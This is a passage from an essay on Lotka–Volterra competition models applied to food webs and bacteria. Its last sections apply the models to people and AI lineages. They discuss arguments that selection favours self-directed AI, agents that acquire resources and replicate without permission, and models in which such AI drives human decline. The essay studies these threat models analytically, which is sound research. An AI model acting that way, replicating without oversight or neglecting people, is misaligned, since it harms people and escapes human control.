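Some of this pattern comes from the method. The conversion makes the per-tonne effect of prey on predator a fixed fraction of the per-tonne effect of predator on prey, so the two are bound to be related. Ecopath also assumes that every population is at equilibrium, and it often lumps plankton and invertebrates into broad groups. The missing self-regulation is a larger problem, because species in the more complex webs might also limit themselves more strongly. Jacquet and colleagues repeated the analysis with self-limitation in proportion to biomass and got the same result, but they had no measurements to compare it with. Their study is good evidence against using May's formula to rank real food webs by stability, but it doesn't show that adding species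 to a given web is harmless.

### Bacteria outside the laboratory

Yonatan, Amit, Friedman and Bashan (2022), in *Complexity–stability trade-off in empirical microbial ecosystems*, found a pattern closer to May's prediction. They compared many samples of the same kind of natural bacterial community to estimate how densely connected it is (its effective connectance), without reconstructing the interactions. If species strongly affect each other, two samples with different members should also differ in the abundances of the species they share. In bacteria from different human body sites, and in bacteria living in sponges from different places, communities with more species had a lower effective connectance. They concluded that the need for stability limits how complex these communities can become.

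This agrees with one part of the food-web results, where interactions were weaker in webs with more species and links. The two studies differ on whether complexity predicts stability, but Jacquet and colleagues calculated the stability of each web, whereas Yonatan and colleagues inferred a stability limit from a trade-off. Other limits could produce the same trade-off. In random communities, for instance, the condition for all species to be present is stricter than May's stability condition and also requires weaker or fewer interactions as species are added.

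The phases seen in the laboratory are harder to identify in nature, because the environment is never constant. Aparicio and Liu (2023), in *Distinct dynamic phases observed in bacterial microcosms*, point out that day-to-day changes in human gut bacteria come mostly from outside influences such as diet. They consider the gut community stable on the whole, but ask whether all its possible species are present or only some, and how far it is from the phase of persistent fluctuations. Vaginal bacteria can change quickly in healthy women, apparently with the menstrual cycle. Fluctuations in a natural community are therefore weak evidence that it has crossed the theory's last threshold, into persistent fluctuations.

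The cultures may fit the theory better than the food webs do because they were assembled differently. Hu and colleagues combined species that mostly had never lived together, which is close to drawing coefficients at random. A food web consists of species that can persist together, and its links depend on which species can eat which. The cultures also consist mainly of competitors, so they lack the stabilising effect of predator–prey interactions, whose coefficients have opposite signs.

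### What a good fit is worth

Researchers often fit Lotka–Volterra equations to measurements of bacterial communities over time. For 20 species, the equations have 380 competition coefficients, 20 carrying capacities and 20 growth rates, or 420 numbers to estimate. Twelve daily samples of 20 species contain only 240 measurements. With more parameters than measurements, the equations can match the data closely even if the bacteria interact in some other way, so a close fit alone is little evidence for the model.

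A better test is to fit the model to some of the data and predict other results, such as which species survive in a new combination. If these predictions succeed, they support the assumption that the effects of competing species add up, at least in the conditions tested. The competition coefficients could still change in a different medium, as they do when bacteria get more food.

Even accurate coefficients don't show how species harm each other. If a coefficient of 0.8 comes from two species eating the same sugar, giving them separate sugars should lower it. If it comes from acid that one species releases, separate sugars might make no difference, but a buffer that holds the pH steady could remove most of the competition. Distinguishing these cases requires an experiment that changes the sugar or the acidity.

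Predictions based on the statistics of a large pool use only a few numbers, such as the size of the pool and the average interaction coefficient, so it is hard to make them fit by adjusting details. But they apply only to whole communities, so they can't be used to work out which nine of twenty species will still be in the flask after six days.

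## Working out the fate of one population among many rivals

The last step is to work out whether one population, the focal population, lasts among the others. This takes much less information than solving the whole community. While the focal population is rare, it hardly affects its rivals, so they stay at the numbers they would have without it. Whether it recovers depends only on the number of each rival and how much one individual of each harms it. For fifty rivals that is 100 numbers, and someone who can count the rivals doesn't need the 2,450 coefficients for their effects on each other.

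### How many rivals it can withstand

Suppose every carrying capacity is 1. Each of S rivals affects the focal population with a coefficient a and every other rival with a coefficient b. By the formula for equal competitors, each rival settles at 1/(1 + (S − 1)b). The load on the focal population is a times the rivals' total, so it recovers from small numbers if

aS/(1 + (S − 1)b) < 1

When b = 0, the rivals don't affect each other and the load is aS, so two rivals with a = 0.6 are enough to exclude the focal population. When b = 1, the rivals' numbers add up to 1 and the load equals a, regardless of how many rivals there are. When b is between 0 and 1, each new rival reduces the others' numbers, but by less than it adds. The load therefore rises with every rival, from a when there is one towards a/b when there are very many.

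The condition can also be written as S(a − b) < 1 − b. For b below 1, this holds for any number of rivals if a is no greater than b. If a is greater than b, the focal population recovers only while S is below (1 − b)/(a − b). For a = 0.6:

| b | Most rivals the focal population can withstand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.55 | 8 |
| 0.58 | 20 |
| 0.6 to 1 | any number |

The coefficient a is likely to exceed b when the rivals specialise in different resources and the focal population needs a little of each. As the bottom rows show, small measurement errors can change the answer. If b is 0.55 and a measurement is out by 0.05, the prediction can change from survival with at most eight rivals to survival with any number. A larger carrying capacity also helps the focal population survive. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the load never reaches 1.2, so a focal population with a capacity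 of 1.2 is safe whatever the number of rivals.

### Weak rivals that exclude it together

The harm is now mutual, with a = 0.6 in both directions and b = 0.5 between rivals. The doubling times assume r = 0.5 per year.

| Rivals | Load on the focal population when rare | Years to double when rare | Focal population at equilibrium | Each rival at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 3.5 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
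| 2 | 0.80 | 7 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 14 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 35 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 1.00 | never | 0 | 0.33 |

Any one of these rivals alone would leave the focal population at 0.63, but the five together exclude it. MacArthur called this diffuse competition. It is easy to miss in the field, because an experimenter who removed one of the five rivals would see the focal population recover to only 0.09 and might conclude that competition hardly matters.

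The population is in danger well before the fifth rival arrives. With four rivals, it dies out if its carrying capacity falls by 4 per cent, and it takes decades to recover from a bad year.

If the focal population survives, its size depends on how strongly it suppresses its rivals. With four rivals, the load leaves it 0.04 of spare capacity. As it grows, it suppresses the rivals, which frees 0.58 of the room each individual takes up. It therefore settles at 0.04/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.09. If it did not harm its rivals, it would settle at 0.04, but it would still take five rivals to exclude it.

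If the focal population affects each rival with a coefficient above 1 but does not meet the condition above, whichever side is established first keeps the other out, as with the activation barrier Case described. If a disaster then let the rivals replace the focal population, it could not return.

Spaak, Carpentier and De Laender (2021), in *Species richness increases fitness differences, but does not affect niche differences*, extend the argument to coefficients that vary. They separate the average harm a rival does from the combined strength of all the rivals. To measure the combined strength, they divide each rival's population by the population it would have alone and add up the results, which gives S/(1 + (S − 1)b) in the equal case. Adding species does not, on average, change the harm per rival, but it raises the combined strength, which eventually levels off.

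Spaak and colleagues then checked 33 published competition matrices, 29 of them for plants, with three to nine species each. The rivals' combined strength rose with the number of species in all but one matrix, and the average harm barely changed in most. However, the original experimenters had measured the coefficients in pairs, so this doesn't test whether the effects of several rivals add up in a mixture. Spaak and colleagues could do the calculation for only 920 of 2,296 species combinations, because in the rest the residents did not coexist stably without the focal species. Excluding those combinations favours communities with weak competition.

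Keeping a and b fixed as rivals are added is also an assumption. In another of their models, species divide a limited range of resources, and each new species moves them all closer together. The average coefficient then rises with the number of species, so the focal population is worse off than the table suggests.

### Rivals that exclude each other or never settle

If b is above 1, the rivals cannot coexist, because any imbalance between them grows. One excludes the others, and the load on the focal population is then a. The focal population recovers if a is below 1, regardless of how many rivals there were at the start. With a = 0.6 in both directions, it settles at 0.63 beside the one remaining rival.

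With a = 1.2, b = 1.5 and ten rivals, the formula gives a load of 0.83, so the focal population can grow. This result is misleading because it assumes an equilibrium in which all ten rivals suppress one another, and that equilibrium is unstable. With r = 0.5 per year, a small lead by one rival doubles about every 40 years. After a few centuries that rival has excluded the others, the load is 1.2, and the focal population, which competition among its rivals had protected, declines towards extinction.

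The newcomer's fate is easier to work out when its rivals fluctuate for ever. *Species assembly in model ecosystems, I* (2010) explains that the general test is whether the newcomer's growth rate, averaged over time, is positive. In the Lotka–Volterra model this rate depends linearly on the rivals' numbers, so only their averages matter. If no rival drifts towards extinction, those averages equal the rivals' numbers at the equilibrium they fluctuate around.

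Liang (2026), in *Mutual Linearity in Nonlinear Population Dynamics*, confirmed this in simulations of the four chaotic competitors that Vano and colleagues found. The competitors' equilibrium numbers add up to about 1.25, so a focal population that each of them harms with equal strength *a* recovers in the long run if *a* is below 0.80, though a small population may die out during a bad stretch before it recovers.

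### A rival that protects

An additional rival can also save the focal population, as in the earlier example where species 1 excludes species 2 unless species 3 is present. Suppose the first rival affects it with a coefficient of 1.2. Alone with that rival, the focal population faces a load of 1.2 and dies out. Now a second rival arrives. It affects the focal population with 0.2 and the first rival with 0.8, and the first rival affects it with 0.6. Between them the two rivals settle where

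N₁ + 0.8N₂ = 1

0.6N₁ + N₂ = 1

which gives N₁ = 0.38 and N₂ = 0.77. The load on the focal population is 1.2 × 0.38 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.62, so it persists. If it has no effect on either rival, it settles at 0.38.

The protector can itself harm the focal population to some extent, since the load would stay below 1 even if the protector's coefficient on that population were as high as 0.69. But the protector has to stay strong. If its carrying capacity fell from 1 to 0.7, it would survive at 0.19, while the first rival would recover to 0.85 and the focal population would be lost. Watching only for the protector's extinction would therefore give no warning of this loss.

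The outcome also depends on when the second rival arrives. Suppose each carrying capacity is 1,000, r is 0.5 per year, and the first rival is already at capacity when it arrives. A focal population of 1,000 then falls below one individual in about 50 years. The second rival, starting from a single individual, needs about 30 years to become common enough to reverse the decline, so it must arrive within roughly the first 25 years. If it comes later, the equations still have an equilibrium with all three populations, but the focal population dies out before reaching it.

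### Adding up the indirect effects

The second rival harms the focal population directly and helps it indirectly by suppressing the first. The inverse of the competition matrix combines the two. Since αN = K, the populations at equilibrium are N = α⁻¹K, where α⁻¹ is the inverse matrix. Each of its entries is the change in one population when one carrying capacity rises by a unit and the others stay the same. For the example above:

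| | K of focal population | K of first rival | K of second rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in focal population | 1 | −2.08 | +1.46 |
| Change in first rival | 0 | 1.92 | −1.54 |
| Change in second rival | 0 | −1.15 | 1.92 |

Suppose the second rival's capacity rises by 0.1. Its numbers rise by 0.19 and the first rival's fall by 0.15. The focal population loses 0.2 × 0.19 ≈ 0.04 from the second rival's increase and gains 1.2 × 0.15 = 0.18 from the first rival's decline. The net gain is about 0.15, which matches the table.

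One can also calculate the 1.46 by adding the second rival's effects on the focal population along every route. The direct route contributes −0.2. The route through the first rival contributes 0.8 × 1.2 = +0.96, which is positive because suppressing a competitor helps the focal population. Other routes first go back and forth between the two rivals, and each round trip multiplies the contribution by 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Summing over all numbers of round trips, including zero, gives (0.96 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.48) = 1.46.

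*Competition-induced increase of species abundance in mutualistic networks* (2018) uses an expansion of this kind, cut off after two steps, to explain why some plants become more abundant when competition increases. The shortened expansion is accurate only when the interactions are weak. Here it would give 0.76, about half the true value.

The ecologist Stephen Levine drew attention to such indirect effects among competitors in 1976. In a 1991 paper in *Ecology*, Stone and Roberts used the inverse matrix to study communities in which every species directly harms every other. They found that 20 to 40 per cent of the effects of one species on another were beneficial on balance. All the effects were harmful only if the species were very similar and the environment almost constant.

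A rough calculation gives a similar result. With ten competitors and an average coefficient of 0.5, about a sixth of the net effects are beneficial when σ = 0.05, and about a third when σ = 0.1. Stone and Roberts also report that field data fit their result. But measurement errors widen the spread of the coefficients, which by itself produces more beneficial effects, so I would not put much weight on the fit to field data.

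Liang shows that the inverse matrix also works for large changes. If something alters only one species' own growth equation, the equilibrium of the whole community moves along a fixed straight line. The line is the same whether the change is to that species' carrying capacity, its self-limitation or its response to the others. In the example, whenever the first rival falls by 0.1, the second rises by 0.06 and the focal population by 0.108, whether hunters, a disease or a poorer diet reduced the first rival. Measuring the community at two of these equilibria is therefore enough to find the line, without knowing any coefficients. The result doesn't apply to a change in temperature, which affects every species.

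As the second rival's capacity rises from 1 to 1.25, the focal population grows from 0.38 to 0.75 because the second rival suppresses the first. At 1.25 the first rival is extinct. Beyond that point the second rival only competes with the focal population, which falls by 0.2 for each further unit of the second rival's capacity.

These results depend on growth rates being linear. *How to predict community responses to perturbations* (2013) applies the inverse matrix to the arrival of new species when growth can be nonlinear, and in that case it works only for fairly small changes. *Higher-order interactions and indirect effects*, which draws on laboratory communities of fruit flies, distinguishes indirect effects that act through changes in abundance from those that change how two species interact. The inverse matrix captures only the first kind, because it treats the interaction coefficients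 as fixed.

The inverse also describes only where the populations end up. A disturbance can grow for a while before it fades. In *Linear response in generalized Lotka-Volterra systems with a finite number of species*, Katayama and Ito (2026) derive an upper limit on how fast it can grow.

### From a threshold to a probability

Rivals rarely all harm the focal population equally. Let its coefficients vary around an average of a with spread σ, and keep the rivals equal among themselves. The load is then a sum of S random terms, with average aS/(1 + (S − 1)b) and standard deviation σ√S/(1 + (S − 1)b). If the coefficients are independent and follow a bell curve, the chance of recovery is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below

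(1 + (S − 1)b − aS)/(σ√S)

With b = 0.5 and σ = 0.2:

| Rivals | a averages 0.4 | a averages 0.5 | a averages 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 5 | 99% | 87% | 50% |
| 10 | 99% | 79% | 21% |
| 20 | over 99% | 71% | 5% |
| 100 | over 99% | 60% | under 1% |

The threshold is still a = b, but it now separates near-certain recovery from near-certain exclusion only when there are many rivals. In the equal model, a focal population exactly at the threshold is safe with any number of rivals, but here its chance of recovery falls towards one half as the number of rivals grows.

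The results in the first column depend heavily on the coefficients being independent. A population that is vulnerable to one rival because of something about itself, such as slow movement or a narrow diet, is probably vulnerable to the others too, and adding more rivals doesn't average out the resulting uncertainty. Suppose any two of its coefficients have a correlation of 0.5. With 20 rivals and an average a of 0.4, the chance of recovery drops from over 99 per cent to about 81 per cent. With an average of 0.6, it rises from 5 per cent to about 30 per cent.

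When the rivals' own coefficients also vary, the mean-field theory gives the distribution of loads. In the earlier pool of 100 species, where 68 survive, a focal population like the rest has a 68 per cent chance of surviving. That chance rises to 92 per cent if its capacity is 1,300 instead of 1,000, and falls to 31 per cent if its capacity is 700. Bunin found that the theory agreed well with simulations of pools as small as 15 species.

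Other models can be much less favourable to a newcomer. Arthur and colleagues work out one case in which a newcomer must be two standard deviations better than average to get in, which happens about 2.5 per cent of the time. In the special class of models studied in *Understanding the invader-driven replicator dynamics* (2025), a newcomer fails if its fitness is below the residents' average, and each successful arrival makes entry harder for the next. A population that could have recovered early in a community's history may be unable to do so later.

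These probabilities reflect ignorance of the coefficients, which have definite values in any particular community and determine whether the focal population can recover. Measuring a few of them may remove most of the uncertainty, because a rival's contribution to the variance of the load is proportional to the square of its population. If two rivals have populations of 0.4 and ten others have 0.05 each, the two account for about 93 per cent of the variance, so it makes sense to measure their coefficients first.

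## Putting people and AI lineages into the model

One can apply the model to people and AI systems by treating people as one population and each AI lineage as another, then deciding what each symbol in the equation represents. As of 2026, rough data exist for population sizes and carrying capacities, but not for the competition coefficients, which mostly determine the outcome.

### What each term would stand for

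An AI lineage has no obvious unit to count as an individual. One could count models, of which a developer releases a few a year, or running copies, which may number in the thousands. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) count instances, where one instance is the fixed amount of computing power needed to run one copy of a reference model. A larger model therefore counts as several instances. They define a lineage as all the instances that share a heritable way of behaving, such as those of one model family. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) count only active systems that can help add more systems. A controller and its subagents count as one unit, and a stored copy that nobody runs does not count. Counting computing power suits questions about who gets the chips and electricity, while counting active systems suits questions about whether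 a population can spread by itself.

Computing power is also easier to measure. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates it for five leading developers. Epoch has to infer these figures. For OpenAI, it starts from the company's power capacity and the mix of chips Nvidia sold each year, according to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The totals include research and training, so they overstate the number of instances serving customers. If each developer counts as one lineage, there are at least five at the frontier, and more if a developer maintains several model families.

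The lead among AI models changes quickly. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports figures from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many performance tests. GPT-4 led for about a year, but since February 2024 the lead has changed 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. But these changes are between models, often from the same developer. Of the first five record-setters in Epoch's table of reasoning models, four are from OpenAI and one is from Google DeepMind, and only two of the four changes moved the lead to another developer. A high score also doesn't imply a large population, since the best model may run on few chips.

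For people, the growth rate r comes from births and deaths. For an AI lineage, it would be how fast instances multiply when chips and money are plentiful, which they rarely are. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, which would make r about 1.4 per year. But the supply of chips probably limited that growth, so the true r would be at least that high. The world's population, by comparison, grows by about 1 per cent a year or less.

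An AI lineage's carrying capacity K is the chips, electricity and money it can obtain. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the world's stock in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip), which need over 10 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. A lineage's K therefore depends on people's decisions about contracts and investment much more than a meadow grass's K does.

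MacArthur's method would calculate the effect of AI on people from the resources they share, such as electricity. At a world average of roughly 400 watts per person, 10 gigawatts is what about 25 million people use, or 0.3 per cent of humanity. But electricity doesn't currently limit the number of people, so this figure is a poor guide to AI's effect on human growth. If N instead counts people who can support themselves by working, an AI system that does their jobs has a positive coefficient and one that creates demand for their labour has a negative one. The coefficient could have opposite signs under the two definitions of N.

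| Term | What it would stand for | Data in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| N, AI lineage | computing power in use | estimates for five developers |
| r, AI lineage | growth when chips and money are plentiful | a lower bound |
| K, AI lineage | chips, electricity and money within reach | the world's stock of chips and its owners |
| Effect of one lineage on another | chips and customers taken, or investment attracted | none in the model's units |
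| Effect of AI on people | human numbers or livelihoods lost or gained per instance | none in the model's units |
| Effect of people on AI | chips, power, repairs and money supplied | clearly helpful now, but of unknown size |

Even the sign of the fourth row is uncertain. A chip can run only one lineage at a time, so with a fixed stock of chips the coefficient would be about 1. But one lineage's commercial success may persuade investors to build data centres that its rivals also use. A model of people and five lineages would have 42 parameters to estimate, while quarterly readings of all six populations supply only 24 numbers a year. The focal-population test from the previous section needs fewer parameters, but they include the harm each lineage does to people.

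### Where the equations do not fit

AI systems depend on people to make the chips, run the power stations and pay the bills. Without people, today's AI lineages would die out, so the coefficient for the effect of people on AI is negative. K then has no meaning for AI, just as it has none for a predator that would starve alone.

If AI also helps people on the whole, the two are mutualists. Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, models them this way, with variables for each agent's resources, trust and social legitimacy instead of headcounts. Written compactly, the equation is

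dx/dt = b − Ax − νx³

Here x lists all the variables, b is outside support, and A combines self-regulation, governance and conflict, minus the mutual benefits. The cubic term stops the runaway growth that strong mutualism causes in Lotka–Volterra equations. If every eigenvalue of A is positive, there is one equilibrium and the system reaches it from any starting point. The eigenvalues are all positive if the damping is stronger than the mutual benefit.

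Much of this follows from how Chakraborty set up the model. Governance enters as damping, so adding more necessarily widens the stable region. The benefits are also symmetric, so a person helps an AI system exactly as much as it helps the person. This symmetry means that a single quantity increases until the system settles, much as one decreases in MacArthur's model of grazers, which rules out endless cycles. The simulations illustrate the equations and do not measure anything in a real society.

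Another difference is that copies of a model share weights, code and data centres, so they can fail together. Suppose a lineage doubles each cycle, except for a 5 per cent chance of a failure that only one affected instance in a hundred survives. If failures strike instances independently, the lineage grows about 1.9-fold per cycle. If they strike all instances at once, long-run growth is about 1.53-fold per cycle, because growth compounds and one bad cycle cancels the growth of several good ones. The Lotka–Volterra equation describes average growth, so it would not capture this difference.

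The coefficients and capacities also change too fast for the lineages to reach equilibrium. The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. By the earlier formula for equal competitors, an imbalance between five equal lineages with competition coefficients of 0.5 and r = 1.4 per year would take about three years to halve. If K tripled every year, it would grow 27-fold in that time. A much higher r would shorten the delay, but the lineages would still never reach an equilibrium calculated from this year's coefficients.

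Growth per head may even rise with numbers. Crawley and Tanaka consider AI agents that acquire resources and add more agents without permission, and that succeed more often when more of them work together. Below a critical number, the population loses agents faster than it adds them and shrinks, and above that number it grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. In the Lotka–Volterra model, a population grows fastest per head when it is rare, so one with a negative invasion growth rate is usually no threat to the residents. With an Allee effect, a lineage that fails as a small group could still succeed as a large one. Crawley and Tanaka's model leaves out rivals and shortages, and it doesn't establish whether any current population is near such a threshold.

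Finally, people decide which AI systems spread, whereas nobody picks which bacteria survive in a lake. Developers, customers and data centre owners choose which models to train further, buy or switch off. Whether their choices protect people is a separate question.

### Does selection favour AI that is indifferent to people?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems and probably favour those that put themselves first. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, explain that he relies on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, some variants survive and spread better than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI systems meet all three, because there are many of them, they differ in how well they compete, and developers carry features over from one model to the next. Competition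 between developers adds to the selection pressure. In nature, helping others evolves mostly among relatives or where the help is returned, and Hendrycks expects neither condition to hold between people and far more capable AI systems.

*Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a Scientific American opinion article from the time of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, describes two states that are run by AI and whose people no longer contribute to the economy. One state serves its people's every need, while the other spends less on them and more on technology, so it grows stronger and may take over the first. If the two start at the same size and the generous state's yearly growth factor is a tenth lower than its rival's, it will be about an eighth of its rival's size after twenty years.

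The example assumes that spending on people yields no return. The article also offers a reason for hope, since bacteria persisted after animals evolved, and people need oxygen and organic food while machines don't. In the model, little overlap in needs means a small competition coefficient. But people and AI systems both use energy and land, and the overlap there could be large.

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen finds Hendrycks's argument too informal to support a probability of doom above 80 per cent. He asks for a formal model of the kind that biologists and economists use. He wants it to account for people spreading and recommending the AI systems that please them, at least early on, since most people don't want ruthless assistants. He also wants it to include contracts that pay AI systems according to results.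 Such contracts might work perfectly if the systems don't mind risk. Systems that do mind risk will shirk somewhat, and if they shirk altogether, people may stop investing in them.

Cowen is right that human choice belongs in the model, but pleasing the user is a different trait from benefiting people in general. A customer may be happy with an AI system that puts other people out of work. Cowen also says it is unclear what selection for pleasing people leads to over time.

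Boudry and Friederich go further and question whether Lewontin's conditions support the conclusion. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. Animals inherit from one or two parents and change in small steps, whereas AI developers borrow ideas from each other and redesign systems in large leaps. Above all, intelligent people direct the changes, so Boudry and Friederich compare AI development with domestication, in which breeders can select for docility and against aggression. They argue that even a ruthless market can resemble domestication, because the competitors have foresight.

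Their argument is strongest where breeders can see the trait they want and gain from it themselves. A farmer notices quickly if a bull is dangerous, but it may take years to find out what an AI system does to society, and the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AI systems that "go feral", meaning that they reproduce without human supervision and compete freely. So the disagreement is largely about how long people will keep choosing between AI systems, and how well they will choose. The definition of natural selection can't settle that, but a model can show how much each of these matters.

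### When helping people pays

Lo and Zhao built such a model. They start from the novelist Samuel Butler's suggestion in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because machines would depend on them. They argue that dependence isn't enough. If an AI lineage helps people and people then build more data centres that every lineage can use, its rivals gain as much as it does without helping. Helping gives a lineage an advantage only if people reward that lineage in particular.

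In this model, each AI instance is either aligned or self-directed. An aligned instance spends a share c of its resources on a service to people, such as public health, while a self-directed instance spends everything on its own replication. The lineage's heritable trait, f, is the probability that an instance is aligned. Time is measured in AI generations, each a cycle of training and deployment lasting roughly three months to a year.

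In a normal cycle, a self-directed instance leaves m successors and an aligned one leaves m(1 − c). With probability p, a shock such as a flaw in the shared weights or a loss of power hits every instance at once, and the instances need restoring. People restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, where s is at least one half. Each instance they restore leaves h_H successors. The lineage may also restore itself, which adds h_A successors per instance.

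| | After a shock | In a normal cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned instance | s × h_H + h_A | m(1 − c) |
| Self-directed instance | (1 − s) × h_H + h_A | m |

To see why helping can pay, suppose that people restore only aligned instances, the lineage can't restore itself, m = 2, h_H = 1 and c = 0.1. Over 20 cycles with one shock, four lineages multiply as follows:

| Aligned share f | Growth over 20 cycles |
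|---|---|
| 0 | extinct |
| 0.1 | 43,000-fold |
| 0.5 | 99,000-fold |
| 1 | 71,000-fold |

Helping slows the fully aligned lineage's growth in all 19 normal cycles, while the lineage with f = 0.1 loses nine tenths of its instances in the shock. The half-aligned lineage does best because alignment protects against the shock, but too much of it slows growth in normal cycles by more than the extra protection makes up for. This result depends on instances failing together. If the same failures struck instances one at a time, a self-directed instance would leave 1.90 successors on average and an aligned one 1.76, so selection would favour no help at all.

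The instances needn't understand any of this, since lineages with a better mix simply outgrow the others. In the long run, the winner is the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth:

p ln[(1 − s)h_H + h_A + f(2s − 1)h_H] + (1 − p) ln[m(1 − fc)]

In the simple case, with s = 1 and h_A = 0, only p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − fc) depends on f. Setting its slope to zero gives p/f = (1 − p)c/(1 − fc), which simplifies to f = p/c. With a shock in one cycle out of 20 and a cost of 10 per cent, f is 0.5. The general result has two deductions:

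f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

If the formula gives a value below 0 or above 1, f* is 0 or 1 respectively. The first deduction accounts for people's mistakes, because self-directed instances that people restore get the insurance anyway. The second accounts for self-reliance, because a lineage that can restore itself needs less insurance. If people restore instances at random, s is one half and f* is 0, however much the AI lineages depend on people.

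### How much help people need

Selection settles on the share of aligned behaviour that is best for the AI lineage, which may be too little for people. Lo and Zhao write the growth of the human population, per human generation, as

γ + Λ(fβ₊ − (1 − f)β₋)

Here γ is growth without AI, β₊ is the benefit from aligned activity and β₋ is the harm from self-directed activity. The factor Λ measures how exposed people are to AI. It rises with the number of instances per person, up to a limit Λ_max. When AI is very abundant, human growth is positive only if f exceeds

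f_req = (β₋ − γ/Λ_max)/(β₊ + β₋)

This example uses a shock probability of 0.05, a cost of 0.10, and invented values for people: γ = 0.2, β₊ = 0.4, β₋ = 0.5 and Λ_max = 1. With these values, f_req is (0.5 − 0.2)/0.9, or one third. The last column gives the change in the human population per generation once exposure is at its limit.

| Accuracy s | Lineage's own restoration, as a share of people's | Aligned share f* | Human numbers per generation |
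|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | +16% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.45 | +11% |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.24 | −8% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0 | −26% |

In the third row, people die out slowly even though natural selection keeps AI lineages doing nearly a quarter of their work for people's benefit. Human numbers halve about every eight generations, or roughly two centuries. Someone who checked only whether AI systems did useful things for people would see nothing wrong. In the fourth row, human numbers halve in about two generations. These declines happen only if AI lineages can, without human help, grow faster than people. If m is 1.5, a lineage that can restore itself at a fifth of the rate people offer easily meets this condition.

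### Dilution and free riding

The aligned share can fall even if AI technology stays the same. If people can carry out only a fixed amount of restoration after each shock, each AI instance gets less of it as instances multiply, and the lineage's own capacity matters more by comparison. In the worked case with s = 0.95, if the ratio of the lineage's own restoration to what people supply starts at 0.05, the aligned share is 0.39 and people increase. If the AI population triples, as the world's stock of AI chips did in 2025, the ratio rises to 0.15, the share falls to 0.29, and people decline. At about eight and a half times the starting number of instances, selection favours no help at all.

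People could avoid diluting their repair capacity by expanding it as fast as AI grows. Some repairs may not need more capacity, since one software patch can restore every copy. Dilution is a greater danger where repair requires replacing chips or supplying power.

People may also stop distinguishing helpful AI systems from the rest, because checking takes effort while the benefits of aligned AI may go to everyone. Lo and Zhao therefore divide people into those who check before restoring and those who restore at random. If the second group gets all the benefits without the effort of checking, it grows faster, and checking disappears over the generations. Restoration then becomes random, and alignment disappears too. In the worked case, with no self-restoration and checkers who are right 95 per cent of the time, at least 54 per cent of people must check for there to be any alignment, and 82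 per cent for f* to exceed one third.

Checking can last if the people who check keep some of the benefit, but only if enough people already do it. When few people check, AI lineages gain nothing from helping, so the checkers get little for their effort.

This mechanism is less convincing than dilution. Lo and Zhao treat checking as a trait that people inherit, so it spreads or dies out through births over many decades. In practice, inspectors, insurers and companies would do most of the checking, and a government can make everyone share the cost through taxes. Countries may still free-ride by leaving the inspections to others, but they can negotiate and change their policies within a few years.

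If people's capacity to restore AI grows with their numbers, more people make AI more helpful, which leads to more people, and a decline reinforces itself in the same way. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that differed only in the timing of the shocks. In 52 per cent, the aligned share reached the level people needed within ten human generations. In one run that ended well, five shocks occurred in the first human generation, compared with one in a run that ended badly. Frequent early shocks slowed the growth of AI and gave people time to build up their capacity to restore it.

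If AI lineages can't restore themselves at all, they can't drive people to extinction in this model. As people decline, they become less able to repair AI, so the next shocks shrink the AI population and people recover. In one simulation, the AI population grew again once people were numerous, much as predators do when their prey recovers.

### How this differs from competition, and what it assumes

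In a Lotka–Volterra model, the effect of an AI lineage on people is a fixed number that the modeler has to supply. In Lo and Zhao's model, it depends on (1 − f)β₋ − fβ₊, and selection among AI lineages determines f. With the values in the worked case, AI harms people on balance if f is below 0.56 and helps them if f is above it. If f is between one third and 0.56, AI does net harm, but people's own growth outweighs it. Entries in a competition matrix measured today could therefore change sign as the lineages evolve, even if no new population arrived.

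The model has no carrying capacities, so people and AI never run short of land or energy. Coexistence therefore means that both grow without limit, and there is no equilibrium to check for feasibility or stability. On a finite planet, some of the runs that end well for people would eventually reach the crowding that Lotka–Volterra equations describe. The lineages don't limit each other either, since they differ only in how fast they grow. The model also leaves out possible alliances between them.

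The model partly meets Cowen's request. It centres on people's choices, and although it has no contracts, lineages that win in the long run behave as if they disliked risk. But the main results leave out the rewards people give in normal cycles, when they buy, fund and recommend the AI systems they like. Those rewards are Cowen's first point and most of what Boudry and Friederich mean by domestication. Lo and Zhao show that they matter greatly. If people judge correctly 95 per cent of the time and their reward adds about 11 per cent to an instance's normal yield, helping leaves the lineage no worse off on balance, and selection favours full alignment however rare shocks are. Lo and Zhao are less optimistic about direct human control over which AI systems replicate, which in their analysis may fail to produce lasting alignment.

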